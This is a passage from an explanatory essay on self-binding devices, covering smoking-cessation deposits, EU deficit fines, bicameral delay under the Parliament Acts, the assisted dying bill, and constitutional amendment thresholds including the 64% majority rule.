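People willing to stake $150 on quitting are presumably more determined to begin with, so the last column, where deposits look three times as effective as rewards, probably overstates their effect. After adjusting for this, Halpern and colleagues estimated that among people who would have accepted either, the quit rate was 13 percentage points higher with deposits than with rewards. That estimate could be off by ten points in either direction, and it depends on how much more likely the willing group was to quit in the first place. Rewards still had the higher quit rate overall because so few people would take the deposit. By twelve months,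 about half the quitters in every group no longer had a clean test, and only the reward groups were still ahead of usual care.

Few people accept a penalty, but it seems to help many of those who do. In a follow-up, *Reward- and Deposit-Based Financial Incentives for Smoking Cessation*, Halpern and French reported that deposits worked particularly well for men, people with higher incomes and people who often failed to pay their bills. According to The Pharmaceutical Journal, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein thought deposits were better if someone could find a way to get people to enrol, and rewards were much better otherwise. He wondered whether a smaller deposit would attract more people. The Philippine trial gives some reason to doubt this, since smokers there could start with a dollar and only 11% did, although they had been stopped in the street and had not volunteered.

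Abramowicz and Ayers (2010), in *Compensating Commitments*, suggest selling the right to collect the penalty. A dieter might have a 10% chance of losing thirty pounds, which would rise to 40% if he had to forfeit $10,000 for failing. Since he would then have a 60% chance of failing, an investor might pay him up to $6,000 for the right to collect the $10,000. He receives this payment at the start and keeps it whether or not he loses the weight. Failing would still cost him $10,000, but the promise now costs him much less on average. The investor also has good reason to collect the money, unlike Rachel's friend.

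### The European deficit rule

Governments have their own reasons to want a penalty. Elster discusses a proposed amendment to the American constitution that would require a balanced budget. He suspects that its supporters mainly worry that Congress can't resist interest groups that lobby for spending. But he thinks legislators may also procrastinate, like Saint Augustine, who asked God for chastity but not yet. Balancing the budget in some later year seems a good idea to them, but when that year comes they want to put it off again. Elster suggests that such an amendment might pass only if it took effect in the next Congress or later.

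Countries that share a currency have a further reason to limit deficits, because one government's borrowing can cause trouble for the others. The European Union's deficit rule is therefore easier to accept than a smoker's deposit, since each government that agrees to be bound also binds its neighbours. This is consistent with Seip's view that politicians only ever try to bind others.

Under the Stability and Growth Pact, a set of EU budget laws, a government's deficit should not exceed 3% of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what the country produces in a year. A separate limit applies to debt. The European Commission, the EU's executive, examines the figures and makes recommendations, and the Council, in which ministers from the member governments vote, makes the decisions. Only countries that use the euro can be fined.

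The procedure is slow. Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 1467/97* (1997), in the version in force since April 2024, ministers normally have four months from the date governments report their figures to decide that a deficit is excessive. They then give the country up to six months to act. If it does not, they have two months to issue a formal notice and another four to impose sanctions, for a total of sixteen months. The procedure pauses while the country complies. If a severe downturn or another exceptional event occurs, ministers can extend the deadline for correcting the deficit, usually by a year. A government that overspends to win an election may well be out of office before any fine is imposed, and taxpayers would pay the fine in any case.

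The current fine is at most 0.05% of GDP for every six months until the country takes effective action. For a country with a GDP of €1 trillion, that is up to €500 million. If its deficit is 4% of GDP, it is €10 billion over the limit, so each half-yearly fine is at most a twentieth of the excess. Paying the fine also adds to the deficit it is meant to reduce.

A deficit above 3% can escape the procedure if it is exceptional, temporary and close to the limit. The Commission must also consider factors such as reforms, public investment and higher defence spending, and give "due and express consideration" to any others the government thinks relevant. Most of these allowances are sensible individually, and a rule that forced spending cuts during a slump could do real harm. But together they make it hard for a finance minister to be sure in advance that a given deficit will bring a fine, which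 means a low p in the calculation above.

### Ministers judging ministers

The Stability and Growth Pact has a reputation for not being enforced. By the usual account, ministers put the deficit procedure on hold for France and Germany, later set fines for Spain and Portugal at zero, and have never made a government pay a fine for its deficit. If that is right, a finance minister planning next year's budget has little reason to expect a fine.

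EU lawmakers evidently thought that ministers had too much say over sanctions. In the preamble to *Regulation (EU) No 1173/2011 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011), they wrote of "mistakes made during the first decade" of monetary union and concluded that the Council's role in decisions on sanctions "should be limited". Elster made an exception for international bodies with powers of enforcement, but the Council consists of governments that may one day exceed the deficit limit themselves, so a minister voting to fine Portugal has to consider how Portugal will vote later.

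The 2011 regulation dealt with this by reversing the vote. Once the Council decides that a euro country has not taken effective action, the Commission has 20 days to recommend a fine of 0.2% of GDP. The fine takes effect unless ministers reject it within ten days by a qualified majority, a supermajority that depends on both the number of countries and their populations. A government facing a fine therefore needs enough allies to reach that threshold, rather than just enough to keep the other side below it, as under an ordinary vote. Ministers who abstain no longer help it.

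This is a clever use of a supermajority, but a country can still avoid a fine in two ways. First, ministers must decide that the country failed to act before it can be fined, and the reversed vote doesn't apply to that decision. Second, the Commission may recommend that the Council reduce or cancel the fine, either because of exceptional economic circumstances or because the government has made a reasoned request. The change therefore moved much of the discretion from the Council to the Commission.

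A penalty that depends on official figures also gives a government a reason to falsify them. Nicotine tests largely solved this problem in the smoking trials, but governments produce their own national statistics. So the 2011 regulation added a separate fine, of up to 0.2% of GDP, for misreporting deficit or debt data deliberately or through serious negligence. Under a decision of July 2014, the Commission used its new powers to investigate the manipulation of statistics in Spain, according to Parltrack, a site that follows EU legislation. Misreporting is probably easier to punish than running a deficit, since a government can use a recession as an excuse for borrowing but not for falsifying its figures.

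In 2024 the EU reduced the fines. Under the older regulation, they had started with a fixed component of 0.2% of GDP, and the Council added a variable one. The new fines have no minimum and are capped at 0.05% of GDP per half-year, although the Council is supposed to increase them every six months if the country still does not comply. The 2011 regulation kept its 0.2%, but the European Commission has since proposed bringing it into line with the smaller, more gradual fines.

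Rachel's friend suggests why it could help to cut a fine that seldom constrains governments. Ministers who would never fine a neighbour in difficulty 0.2% of GDP might be willing to fine it a quarter of that. The smaller fine has to be four times as likely as the old one to have the same expected cost, or twice as likely if the country ends up paying for a full year. Where the old chance was close to zero, even four times that chance is small. But it is still a guess that ministers will be more willing to impose the smaller fine, and the reform left the decision with the same people.

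Abramowicz and Ayers suggest giving the right to collect to investors, who would want the money. A government could sell bonds that pay a dollar for every dollar of its budget deficit. Investors would pay in advance for the chance of a payout, which would make the commitment cheaper for the government, and sympathy would not stop them from collecting when payment fell due. But investors who profit from deficits would have a reason to lobby for them, and Abramowicz and Ayers count bondholders' political influence among the scheme's difficulties.

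### Costs other than fines

Defenders of the deficit rule can reply that it does not depend on fines, since a government may change its budget to avoid a public reprimand. The procedure exposes the government to public criticism at several points. The Council publishes its decision that a deficit is excessive, the government has to publish a report on its response, and a committee of the European Parliament may invite it to a public discussion. Ministers who depart from the Commission's recommendations are also expected to explain why in public. The preamble to the 2011 regulation mentions "public peer pressure" as one purpose of such debates.

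This is plausible but hard to show. If countries with strict budget rules have smaller deficits, voters who dislike borrowing may have produced both, much as determined smokers were the ones willing to put down $150. In that trial, adjusting for who chose the deposit reduced its advantage over rewards from 35 percentage points to 13, and the trial used random assignment, which nobody can arrange for national budgets. A deficit that falls after a reprimand is also weak evidence, because deficits fall when a recession ends too.

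When Elster wrote, the Norwegian government could instruct the central bank as long as it told parliament. The law relied on embarrassment alone to discourage interference, which it made no slower or more difficult. Elster calls the rule only quasi-constitutional because it was in an ordinary statute. The Czech Republic, by contrast, has written the independence of its central bank into the constitution.

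Norway chose a penalty that was nearly certain to arrive but uncertain in size. No minister had to vote for it and no official could waive it, since it began as soon as parliament heard about the instruction, and the opposition could be relied on to criticize the government. The damage would depend on the government's strength. A cabinet with a loyal majority and a popular reason for cutting interest rates might suffer almost none. In a real emergency that could be an advantage, because a government with a good case could make it openly and go ahead.

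## Delay through a second chamber: the British and American legislatures

Many legislatures have two houses that must both consider a bill, an arrangement called bicameralism. People who defend the second house as a guard against hasty laws usually give two reasons. It adds delay because it holds its own debates and votes, and its members are supposed to be calmer than those of the first house because they are older, serve longer or depend less on the voters' mood. Either effect could occur without the other, since a second house would add delay even if its members were just like those of the first.

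At the Philadelphia convention of 1787, Madison expected a second chamber to prevent rash decisions mainly because its members would be calmer. Elster quotes him as saying that democratic communities, like individuals, may know their own weakness and want friends to check them when passion takes hold. The Senate's design reflects this. Senators must be at least 30 years old, against 25 for members of the House of Representatives. They serve six years instead of two, and only a third of them face election at a time. State legislatures chose them until 1913. But the Constitution sets no minimum interval between the two chambers' votes, so any delay comes from procedural rules that each chamber writes and can set aside.

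In Paris in 1789, the deputy Lally-Tollendal praised the two houses of the British parliament for once handing powers back to the king, which he believed they had done to protect the people from themselves. He and his allies wanted a French senate, but on September 10 the assembly voted overwhelmingly for a single chamber, largely because deputies expected nobles to fill a second. Another deputy, Sieyès, had suggested splitting the assembly into sections that would debate separately and then add up their votes. This would have given each proposal several hearings without creating a separate class of member.

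The deputies' suspicion was reasonable, because members of a second chamber can stay calm when the nation is impassioned and still care a great deal about their own privileges. Elster writes that in April 1814 Napoleon's senate drafted a constitution that gave the existing senators strong powers and extravagant economic benefits. Public indignation allowed Louis XVIII to defeat the plan.

### The king's suspensive veto

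The French assembly gave the king a suspensive veto the day after it rejected a second chamber. The veto's only function was delay, since it worked the same way whether or not the king was wise. Under the constitution of 1791, he could refuse a decree but not amend it. If the next two legislatures passed the decree again in the same terms, it became law without his consent.

Each legislature was to sit for two years. A decree passed on the last day of one legislature would therefore be delayed at least two years, until the next-but-one legislature met, and a decree passed on the first day at least four. Voters would elect two new assemblies in the meantime. This was far longer than a momentary passion takes to fade, and long enough that the delay itself could make calm people furious.

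In late 1791, Louis XVI vetoed decrees against émigrés and against priests who refused an oath to the state. In June 1792, with France at war, he blocked decrees to deport such priests and to set up a camp of 20,000 troops near Paris. None of these decrees could have become law over his objection before 1795. A crowd invaded his palace on June 20 to demand that he give way, and an insurrection on August 10 brought down the monarchy. The veto had made the king personally responsible for the delay, which made him an obvious target for anyone who wanted to end it.

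### What a second vote adds

Suppose two chambers each have a 0.8 probability of passing a rash bill. If they decide independently, the probability that both pass it is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If they share the same mood, so that the second always votes as the first did, the probability is still 0.8 and the second chamber adds no protection against the bill.

Suppose each chamber has a 0.8 chance of passing a bill. Let ρ be the correlation between their decisions, which is 0 when they are independent and 1 when they always match. In most real cases, ρ is somewhere between 0 and 1. The chance that both chambers pass the bill is 0.64 + 0.16ρ.

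| Correlation between the chambers | Chance that the bill passes both | Share of rash bills passed by the first chamber that the second stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 10% |
| 1 | 0.80 | none |

Even in the best case here, the second chamber stops only one rash bill in five. If its members are calmer and would pass the bill with probability 0.4, independently of the first chamber, the chance that both chambers pass it falls to 0.32. A delay could produce the same result with equally excitable members if the mood had faded by the second vote, and in that case the first chamber could vote again itself.

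The same calculation applies to good bills. If each chamber independently passes a good bill with probability 0.9, only 81% of good bills get through both, and the second chamber stops one in ten of those the first approved.

### The House of Lords and the Parliament Acts

The House of Lords was not designed to restrain passion. Elster mentions the changing justifications for bicameralism as an example of how people can keep an institution for reasons quite different from those for which it was created. Until 1911 the Lords, then a mostly hereditary chamber with a permanent Conservative majority, could reject any bill outright. In 1909 they rejected the Liberal government's budget, and after two general elections and a threat to create hundreds of new Liberal peers, they accepted a law that limited their power.

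The Parliament Act of 1911 let the elected House of Commons pass most bills without the Lords' consent after about two years. A second act, in 1949, cut this to about one. To override the Lords, the Commons must now pass the same bill in two successive sessions, with at least a year between its first main debate in the first session and its final approval in the second. The Lords must also receive the bill at least a month before each session ends. According to the Institute for Government's *The Parliament Acts*, this delays a bill by at least 13 months. The Lords can delay bills on tax and spending by only a month.

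The Lords kept a full veto over any bill that would extend a parliament beyond five years. This exception is sensible because it stops a majority in the Commons from cancelling the next election by itself. But it may have the same gap that Elster found in the German and Romanian lists of protected provisions, since the Commons might be able to use the 1911 procedure to remove the veto itself. The Commons used that procedure to pass the 1949 act, which shortened the procedure's own delay. The House of Lords Library records that several constitutional lawyers doubted whether this was legal, but nine law lords upheld the act in 2005. Most of those who discussed the veto said that the Commons could not remove it in the same way, but the senior law lord, Lord Bingham, thought that it could.

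Seven acts have become law over the Lords' objection.

| Act | Government | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Government of Ireland Act 1914 | Liberal | Gave Ireland its own parliament |
| Welsh Church Act 1914 | Liberal | Ended the Church of England's official status in Wales |
| Parliament Act 1949 | Labour | Shortened the Lords' delay |
| War Crimes Act 1991 | Conservative | Allowed trials for certain Second World War crimes |
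| European Parliamentary Elections Act 1999 | Labour | Introduced voting by party list |
| Sexual Offences (Amendment) Act 2000 | Labour | Equalised the age of consent for gay men |
| Hunting Act 2004 | Labour | Banned hunting with dogs in England and Wales |

Six of the seven Acts passed under the Parliament Acts without the Lords' consent came from Liberal or Labour governments. The Conservatives governed for most of the twentieth century, so unless they were much less rash than the other two parties, the Lords were mainly delaying laws that most peers disliked.

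The delay has led to only minimal amendments to bills taking this route, according to *The assisted dying bill* (England and Fox, 2026). The Commons may attach "suggested amendments" on the second attempt to offer a compromise, but it has formally proposed them only twice, and the Lords have never accepted one. In 2004 the Commons offered to postpone the hunting ban until the summer of 2006. The Lords didn't agree, and the ban began in February 2005.

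The delay mattered most in Ireland, where it inflamed the dispute instead of cooling it. The government introduced its Irish bill in April 1912 and could not enact it until September 1914. In the meantime, unionists in Ulster raised a private army and smuggled in rifles. By the time the bill became law, Britain was at war with Germany. Parliament suspended the act at once, and it never took effect.

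The list of seven makes the Lords look weaker than they are, since a bill appears on it only if the Commons persisted. The Institute for Government counts three other bills that the Commons sent up a second time and the Lords then accepted. A government may also drop or soften a bill because it lacks time for a second attempt, which a list of acts would not show.

### The assisted dying bill

A majority in the House of Commons recently had to vote a second time for a bill that would have let adults in England and Wales with less than six months to live ask for help to die, subject to the approval of two doctors and a panel. Kim Leadbeater, a backbencher, introduced the bill in October 2024, and the government stayed neutral. According to the Institute for Government's *What has happened to the assisted dying bill?*, the Commons backed it by 330 votes to 275 that November and by 314 to 291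 in June 2025.

Members of the Lords tabled more than 1,200 amendments to the bill and spent 14 days on them in committee. The bill was still in committee when the session ended in spring 2026, and it fell because a backbencher's bill cannot carry over into the next session. England and Fox note that the Lords had agreed to three amendments. The Lords never held a final vote on the bill, but running out of time counts as a rejection under the Parliament Acts.

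Lauren Edwards, another backbencher, brought back a near-identical bill in June 2026, and its supporters hoped to use the Parliament Acts if the Lords stalled again. The bill never reached the Lords because the Commons rejected it by 286 votes to 270 on September 11, 2026, as reported in Associated Press' *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying in England and Wales* (2026).

In the Lords, the delay looks much more like obstruction than a cooling-off period. The Associated Press wrote that unelected lawmakers had "effectively filibustered" the bill, and Humanists UK blamed a minority of peers in *Lauren Edwards MP’s Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill published*. Peers could point to real problems. Medical colleges had serious concerns about safeguards, and a cancer surgeon in the Commons said his own six-month prognoses were wrong as often as right. But a chamber trying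 to fix a bill would normally vote on its most important amendments and send them back.

There was also little danger of haste with the UK's assisted dying bill. ABC News' *UK lawmakers to vote again on whether to allow assisted dying* (2026) reported that the bill allowed four years for implementation, so nobody could have used it before about 2031.

Some members of the Commons did reconsider. Janet Daby, who had supported the earlier bill, said she had dreamed about death because she was never entirely comfortable with her vote. But most of the change came from members who stopped voting. Between June 2025 and September 2026, the bill lost 44 supporters, but votes against it also fell, by five. Nugent (2026), in *UK End of Life Bill falls*, counts more than fifty Labour members who did not vote, up from around twenty on each earlier occasion. Some may have had doubts, and others may have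 followed the new prime minister, Andy Burnham. He abstained so as not to influence the debate, whereas his predecessor had supported the bill.

Some supporters may also have turned against the bill because the rules made it hard to amend. To qualify under the Parliament Acts, the second bill had to be almost identical to the first. A member who accepted the principle but had come to want stronger safeguards could not count on getting them, because the Lords would have had to agree. A majority that has second thoughts during the delay can therefore do little about them except give up the bill.

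The majority had already shrunk from 55 to 23 before the Lords received the bill. Scotland's parliament, which has only one chamber, reversed its position on a similar bill without another body delaying it. It supported the bill in principle in May 2025 and voted it down in March 2026.

### Legislatures that gave up their second chamber

If second chambers prevented many hasty laws, places that abolished theirs should have begun to legislate faster or more often. Nebraska is the only American state to have abolished its second chamber in modern times. Its legislature passed 192 bills in 110 days in its last two-chamber session, in 1935, and 214 bills in 98 days in its first one-chamber session, in 1937. An 11% rise in bills passed and an 11% fall in session length are small changes, and the comparison covers only one session before and one after, with no other state for comparison. The number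 of laws passed is also a poor measure of rashness. A second chamber writes its own bills as well as blocking those of the first, so removing it could raise or lower the total.

Nebraska kept some delay in its legislative process. Its constitution forbids a final vote on a bill until five legislative days after the bill is introduced, and its legislature debates each bill in several rounds.

New Zealand abolished its appointed upper house in 1950, after the prime minister packed it with members who had agreed to vote to abolish it. The remaining chamber can act quickly. After a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch on March 15, 2019, parliament took 26 days to ban most semi-automatic weapons, voting 119 to one on April 10. The US Congress had once acted faster, even with two chambers.

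Comparisons between countries are also difficult because federations usually keep a second chamber to represent their states or provinces, while small unitary countries such as Denmark and Sweden have found it easier to do without one. Differences in how these countries legislate may therefore have little to do with the number of chambers.

### Two chambers in the autumn of 2001

On September 14, 2001, three days after the attacks on New York and Washington, both houses of Congress authorised the president to use force against those responsible and anyone who had harboured them. The Senate voted 98 to 0 and the House 420 to 1. President George W. Bush signed the resolution on September 18. No committee held hearings or reported on it, and the two chambers voted within hours of each other. Congressional leaders had at least narrowed the White House's first draft, which would have covered future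 acts of terrorism and aggression by anyone.

Of the 519 members of Congress who voted on the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force, only Representative Barbara Lee voted against it. The members' votes were almost perfectly correlated, and the senators' greater age and longer terms made no visible difference.

The USA PATRIOT Act, which widened the government's powers of search and surveillance, took six weeks. The Senate passed its version by 96 to 1 on October 11, after leaders brought it to the floor without the usual committee stage. The House Judiciary Committee had unanimously approved a more cautious bill, but shortly before the House vote on October 12, leaders replaced it with a text much closer to the Senate's, which passed by 337 to 79. The House passed the final version by 357 to 66 on October 24, the Senate passed it by 98 to 1 the next day, and Bush signed it on October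 26.

The House suspended its rules for the October 24 vote. This procedure limits debate to 40 minutes and bars floor amendments, but requires two thirds of the votes. Like the Bulgarian amendment rule, it requires a larger majority instead of a delay, and that majority is easy to reach when members are frightened.

On October 15, an aide to the Senate's majority leader, Tom Daschle, opened a letter containing anthrax, and much of Congress had to leave its offices. Without further events like this, six weeks might have been long enough for some of the fear to fade.

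### Whether delay does more harm than panic

The legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule think that critics of such laws worry too much about panic. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), they argue that fear can be useful in an emergency, because it makes officials pay attention and overcomes the inertia that kept them from fixing known problems. They also doubt that legislators and judges are any calmer than the executive. If everyone is afraid, they say, a further round of approval won't filter out the fear, but it will take up time when time is most valuable.

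The arithmetic of two chambers supports much of Posner and Vermeule's argument. An emergency pushes the correlation between the chambers' votes towards 1, so a second vote stops the fewest mistakes when delay does the most harm. Their argument is therefore hard to answer if the only safeguard is a second chamber voting in the same week.

Their argument is weaker against a longer wait, because not everything governments do in an emergency is urgent. Congress had good reason to authorise force quickly in September 2001, but most of the PATRIOT Act made lasting changes to the law, some of which had been under discussion for years. Posner and Vermeule could reply that these reforms were already overdue, but such reforms could usually have waited until spring 2002.

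A government can also act at once and reconsider later. A sunset clause makes a law lapse on a set date unless the legislature renews it. This avoids the harms of delay that Posner and Vermeule emphasise, although a rash law can still do damage before it expires.

A second chamber makes a rash law harder to pass, but also harder to repeal. Sunset clauses reverse the second effect. Suppose that some years after a panic, each chamber independently has a 50% chance of wanting to drop a law. If the law is permanent, both must vote to repeal it, which happens 25% of the time. If it has a sunset clause, either chamber can end it by refusing to renew it, which happens 75% of the time.

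Congress kept most of what it had passed in the 2001 PATRIOT Act. Sixteen sections were due to expire at the end of 2005. A minority of senators delayed the renewal long enough to win some modest safeguards. In March 2006, after two short extensions, Congress made fourteen of the sixteen permanent. Calmer legislators may have looked again and found most of the law sound, or few of them may have wanted to be blamed for the next attack.

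The other two sections covered wiretaps that follow a suspect between phones and orders for business records. Congress renewed them several times with little change. In 2013, the contractor Edward Snowden revealed that the government was using the business-records section to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. Both sections lapsed on June 1, 2015, and the next day Congress restored them with a ban on that kind of bulk collection. They lapsed again in March 2020, when the two chambers failed to agree on another renewal.

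The deadline gave reformers leverage in 2015 because the powers would expire if Congress did nothing. But earlier deadlines had not been enough to bring reform, when most of the public and many in Congress did not know how officials were using the law.

The 2001 authorisation of force, which Congress passed in three days, had no end date. Two decades later, presidents were still using it to fight groups that had not existed when it was passed.

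## Amendment thresholds: Norway, Sweden, Germany and the United States

A second vote taken in the same mood as the first adds little protection against a rash decision, so rules for amending constitutions usually require a larger majority, more time or both. Norway, Sweden, Germany and the United States combine these requirements differently.

| Country | First step | Final step | Required wait |
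|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Publication of a proposal in the first three years of a four-year parliament | Two thirds in the next parliament, in its first three years | At least a year, including an election |
| Sweden, until March 2027 | Simple majority | Simple majority for the same text | An election |
| Sweden, from April 2027 | Half of all members | Two thirds of all members, for the same text | An election |
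| Germany | Two thirds of all members of the Bundestag, the elected chamber | Two thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat, where state governments vote | None |
| United States | Two thirds in both houses of Congress | Three quarters of the states (38 of 50) | None |

Norway's parliament can only accept or reject the published text, so voters know at the election exactly what their new representatives may adopt. In the United States, the wait depends on how quickly the states ratify. They took 100 days to ratify the amendment that lowered the voting age to 18 in 1971, but almost 203 years to ratify one on congressional pay that Congress had proposed in 1789. Article V of the US Constitution also lets two thirds of the states call for a convention to propose amendments, but Elster notes that the states have never done so.

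### Sweden raises its threshold

Sweden's two votes are meant to leave "time for reflection", according to *Constitutional amendments pending decision*, a guide from the Riksdag, Sweden's parliament. The time between them varies widely because it depends on how close the first vote is to an election. A change protecting the parliamentary ombudsmen had its first vote in June 2023 and its second in November 2026, according to Karpmyr's *Riksdagen ger grönt ljus till flera grundlagsändringar* (2026). A package on abortion, citizenship and criminal gangs had only 175 days between votes, from May 20 to November 11, 2026, on the dates given in the Riksdag's *Yes to constitutional amendments on abortion, citizenship and freedom of association* (2026). A proposal must normally reach the chamber at least nine months before the election, but parliament's constitutional committee can waive this rule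 by a five-sixths vote.

On November 4, 2026, the Riksdag adopted a stricter requirement for the second vote on constitutional amendments. From April 1, 2027, at least half of all members must support an amendment in the first vote and two thirds in the second, after an election, according to the Riksdag's *Stärkt skydd för demokratin och domstolarnas oberoende (vilande grundlagsförslag)* (2026). Two thirds of the 349 members is 233, so 117 members can block an amendment by voting against it or staying away.

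The reform began as something close to self-binding, because parties likely to govern agreed to limit what they could do in office. *Political Consensus in the Balance* (Ruotsi, 2025) recounts that a committee of all the parties proposed it in March 2023 without dissent. But the Sweden Democrats, then the second-largest party, turned against the new threshold in May 2025. They asked for a referendum, which a third of the members can force, but the Riksdag voted the request down. The final vote was 284 to 61, according to *Sweden Locks In Democratic Safeguards* (Teige, 2026). The votes in favor came from 81% of all members, so the change easily cleared the threshold it created.

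The Sweden Democrats objected to requiring a two-thirds majority for every amendment, including urgent ones such as those on banning criminal organisations and revoking citizenship. Parliament adopted amendments on both subjects a week after the November vote, while the old rule still applied.

Other critics wanted stricter rules only for the provisions that protect democracy, because the new threshold also covers minor technical changes. The government replied that it was extremely hard to say which provisions deserved more protection. Aidt and Giovannoni (2004), in *Constitutional Rules*, analyse this problem with a mathematical model. If some reforms would do great harm, the best single threshold may be so high that it blocks nearly everything. Separate thresholds for different subjects do better if a proposal's subject is a good guide to the harm it would do and is easy to determine.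 Sweden's government was in effect arguing that the second condition did not hold.

### A surge in an assembly of 100

An example shows why a country might want both a waiting period and a supermajority. In an assembly of 100, 45 members favour a change, and a surge of feeling wins over another 22. The change now has 67 votes, just enough for two thirds. If half of those 22 change their minds during a waiting period, 56 supporters remain, enough for a simple majority but not for two thirds.

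| What happens to support | Simple majority at once | Simple majority after a wait | Two thirds at once | Two thirds after a wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surge to 67, then 56 | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Surge to 67, then 48 | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Steady at 60 | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Steady at 70 | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

With a simple majority and a wait, the change fails only if at least 17 of the 22 converts change their minds. With a two-thirds rule and no wait, it passes with exactly the votes it needs. With both a two-thirds rule and a wait, it fails if even one convert changes their mind.

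The combination is therefore much stronger than either device alone, but it blocks good changes as easily as bad ones. If 60 members steadily support a proposal and 40 oppose it, the two-thirds rule blocks it whether it serves a selfish interest or is a sound reform.

Several countries, like Bulgaria, allow a shorter wait if the majority is larger. Finland normally requires a simple majority before an election and two thirds after it, but parliament can skip the election if five sixths of those voting declare the amendment urgent. Norway's parliament can transfer limited powers to an international organisation by a three-quarters majority, without waiting for an election. It approved membership of the European Economic Area this way in 1992, by 130 votes to 35. In Sweden, the law on parliament's own procedures can be changed either by the two-vote route or by a single vote with a majority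 of at least three quarters, according to Legislationline.

Suppose the assembly of 100 can skip the wait with 75 votes. The surge to 67 still has to wait, and fails. But a surge that wins 30 converts reaches 75 and succeeds at once, even if half of those converts would have cooled off during a wait, leaving 60 votes, too few for two thirds.

### Germany's outgoing parliament

Since 2009, Germany's constitution has contained a "debt brake", which limited the federal government's deficit to 0.35% of GDP after adjusting for the state of the economy. In March 2025 the outgoing parliament loosened it with the required two-thirds majority, after an election but before the newly elected members had taken their seats.

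- February 23: Voters elected a new Bundestag.
- March 4: The Christian Democrats, led by Friedrich Merz, and the Social Democrats announced their plan.
- March 13: The old Bundestag held its first debate on it.
- March 14: The Greens agreed to support it, after securing €100 billion for climate spending.
- March 18: The old Bundestag passed it by 512 votes to 206, with 489 needed.
- March 21: The Bundesrat approved it with 53 of its 69 votes, with 46 needed.
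- March 25: The new Bundestag met for the first time.

The amendment exempted most defence spending above 1% of GDP from the debt brake, let the states borrow more and created a €500 billion fund for infrastructure. The Bundestag held its final vote only two weeks after the announcement.

The plan's backers hurried because they would not have enough votes in the new Bundestag. It has 630 members, so an amendment needs 420 votes, and the three parties behind the plan had won 413 seats. The far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) and the Left party had won 216 between them, enough to block an amendment.

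Both parties went to the Federal Constitutional Court, which refused to stop the session. It held that the old parliament keeps its full powers until the new one meets. The constitution allows up to 30 days for that, and the politicians used all 30. The court also declined to postpone the vote for members who complained that they had too little time to study the plan.

Supporters had a serious case for acting quickly. On February 28, President Donald Trump had quarrelled publicly with Ukraine's president, and European governments doubted that they could still rely on American protection. The parties in favour had also won nearly two thirds of the new seats, so it was hard to accuse them of defying the voters. There is also a reason for the old parliament to keep its powers until the new one meets, since a country without a working parliament for a month could not respond to an attack.

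Opponents replied that voters had just elected a parliament in which the plan lacked the necessary votes, and that many of the members deciding on it would never face those voters again. Merz had defended the debt brake during the campaign. The Left also wanted to loosen it, though not for rearmament, so the new parliament might have found a two-thirds majority for a different package. But the Christian Democrats had ruled out working with the Left, and even if they had relented, agreeing on such a package would have taken time.

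The three parties still wanted the change after March 25, and a few months of waiting would probably not have altered many minds, so the German case doesn't look much like a surge. The timing let them avoid needing a two-thirds majority in the new parliament. If Germany had required an election between two votes, the old parliament could not have passed the amendment alone. The three parties' 413 members in the new parliament could have confirmed it easily under Sweden's old rule, but they would have been seven votes short under Sweden's new one. Germany would then have had to bargain with the amendment's opponents or rearm within the old limit. Whether that would have been better depends on how urgent one thinks rearmament was.

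### Why 64% might be enough

The 64% rule that Elster mentions is a remedy for voting cycles. Suppose one voter ranks three policies A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever policy is in force, a majority prefers another, so under a simple-majority rule the group could keep switching policies for ever.

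Requiring a majority of more than two thirds prevents cycles when there are only three options. If more than two thirds of voters prefer A to B, and more than two thirds prefer B to C, then more than a third must hold both preferences. These voters prefer A to C, so fewer than two thirds can prefer C to A. But MacIver (2017) points out that the necessary threshold rises with the number of options. For N options it is 1 − 1/N, which is 75% for four and 90% for ten. Only unanimity rules out cycles for any number of options.

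Caplin and Nalebuff (1988), in *On 64%-Majority Rule*, showed that a far lower threshold works if voters are similar enough. In the simplest version of their model, each voter's ideal policy is a point on a map, with axes such as the level of taxes and the size of the army. Each voter prefers whichever policy lies closer to his own point. The voters' points must be crowded around the middle and thin out from there, with no second cluster elsewhere.

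A straight line through the average of all these points divides the voters into two groups. If the map has n dimensions, the larger group can contain at most 1 − (n/(n + 1))ⁿ of the voters. This is 50% in one dimension, 56% in two and 58% in three. As the number of issues grows, the maximum approaches 63.2% but never exceeds it, so 64% is a safe threshold for any number of issues.

Cycles then become impossible because every successful change moves policy closer to the average point. When voters choose between an old policy and a new one, a straight line divides the two sides. If 64% choose the new policy, their side must include the average point, so the new policy is closer to that point than the old one was. No series of changes can therefore lead back to where it began. *Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991) later extended the result to a much wider range of distributions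 and showed that under a 64% rule, no alternative can beat the policy that the average voter likes best.

Elster says that nobody adopted a supermajority rule for amendments in order to prevent cycles, but the rules may do so anyway. Some supermajority rules are much older than the theory. In Venice, under a procedure from 1268, the final committee of 41 electors needed 25 votes, or 61%, to choose the doge. Coggins and Perali (1998) report in *Sixty-Four Percent Majority Rule in Ducal Venice* that this threshold agrees with Caplin and Nalebuff's formula.

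The proof's weak point is its assumption that voters are similar. It doesn't apply to a country split into two hostile camps, because the voters form two clusters on the map, and such a country probably needs a stable constitution most. The result also allows a bad policy far from the centre to survive indefinitely if no alternative has the support of more than 60% of voters.

Elster, who credits the point to Aanund Hylland, adds that a 64% rule may leave many questions undecided because no proposal reaches the threshold. This is tolerable for a constitution, since the old text stays in force, but an annual budget has no old text to fall back on.

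### Do stricter rules mean fewer amendments?

The political scientist Donald Lutz made the best-known attempt to measure how hard constitutions are to amend, in *Toward a Theory of Constitutional Amendment* (1994). He used the American states to estimate how much each type of hurdle, such as a larger majority or a referendum, reduced the chance of an amendment. He then scored the difficulty of each country's procedure by adding up its hurdles, and compared the scores of about thirty countries with the number of amendments they passed per year.

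| Country | Lutz's difficulty score | Amendments per year |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.10 | 0.13 |
| Norway | 3.35 | 1.14 |
| Germany | 1.60 | 2.91 |
| Sweden | 1.40 | 4.72 |

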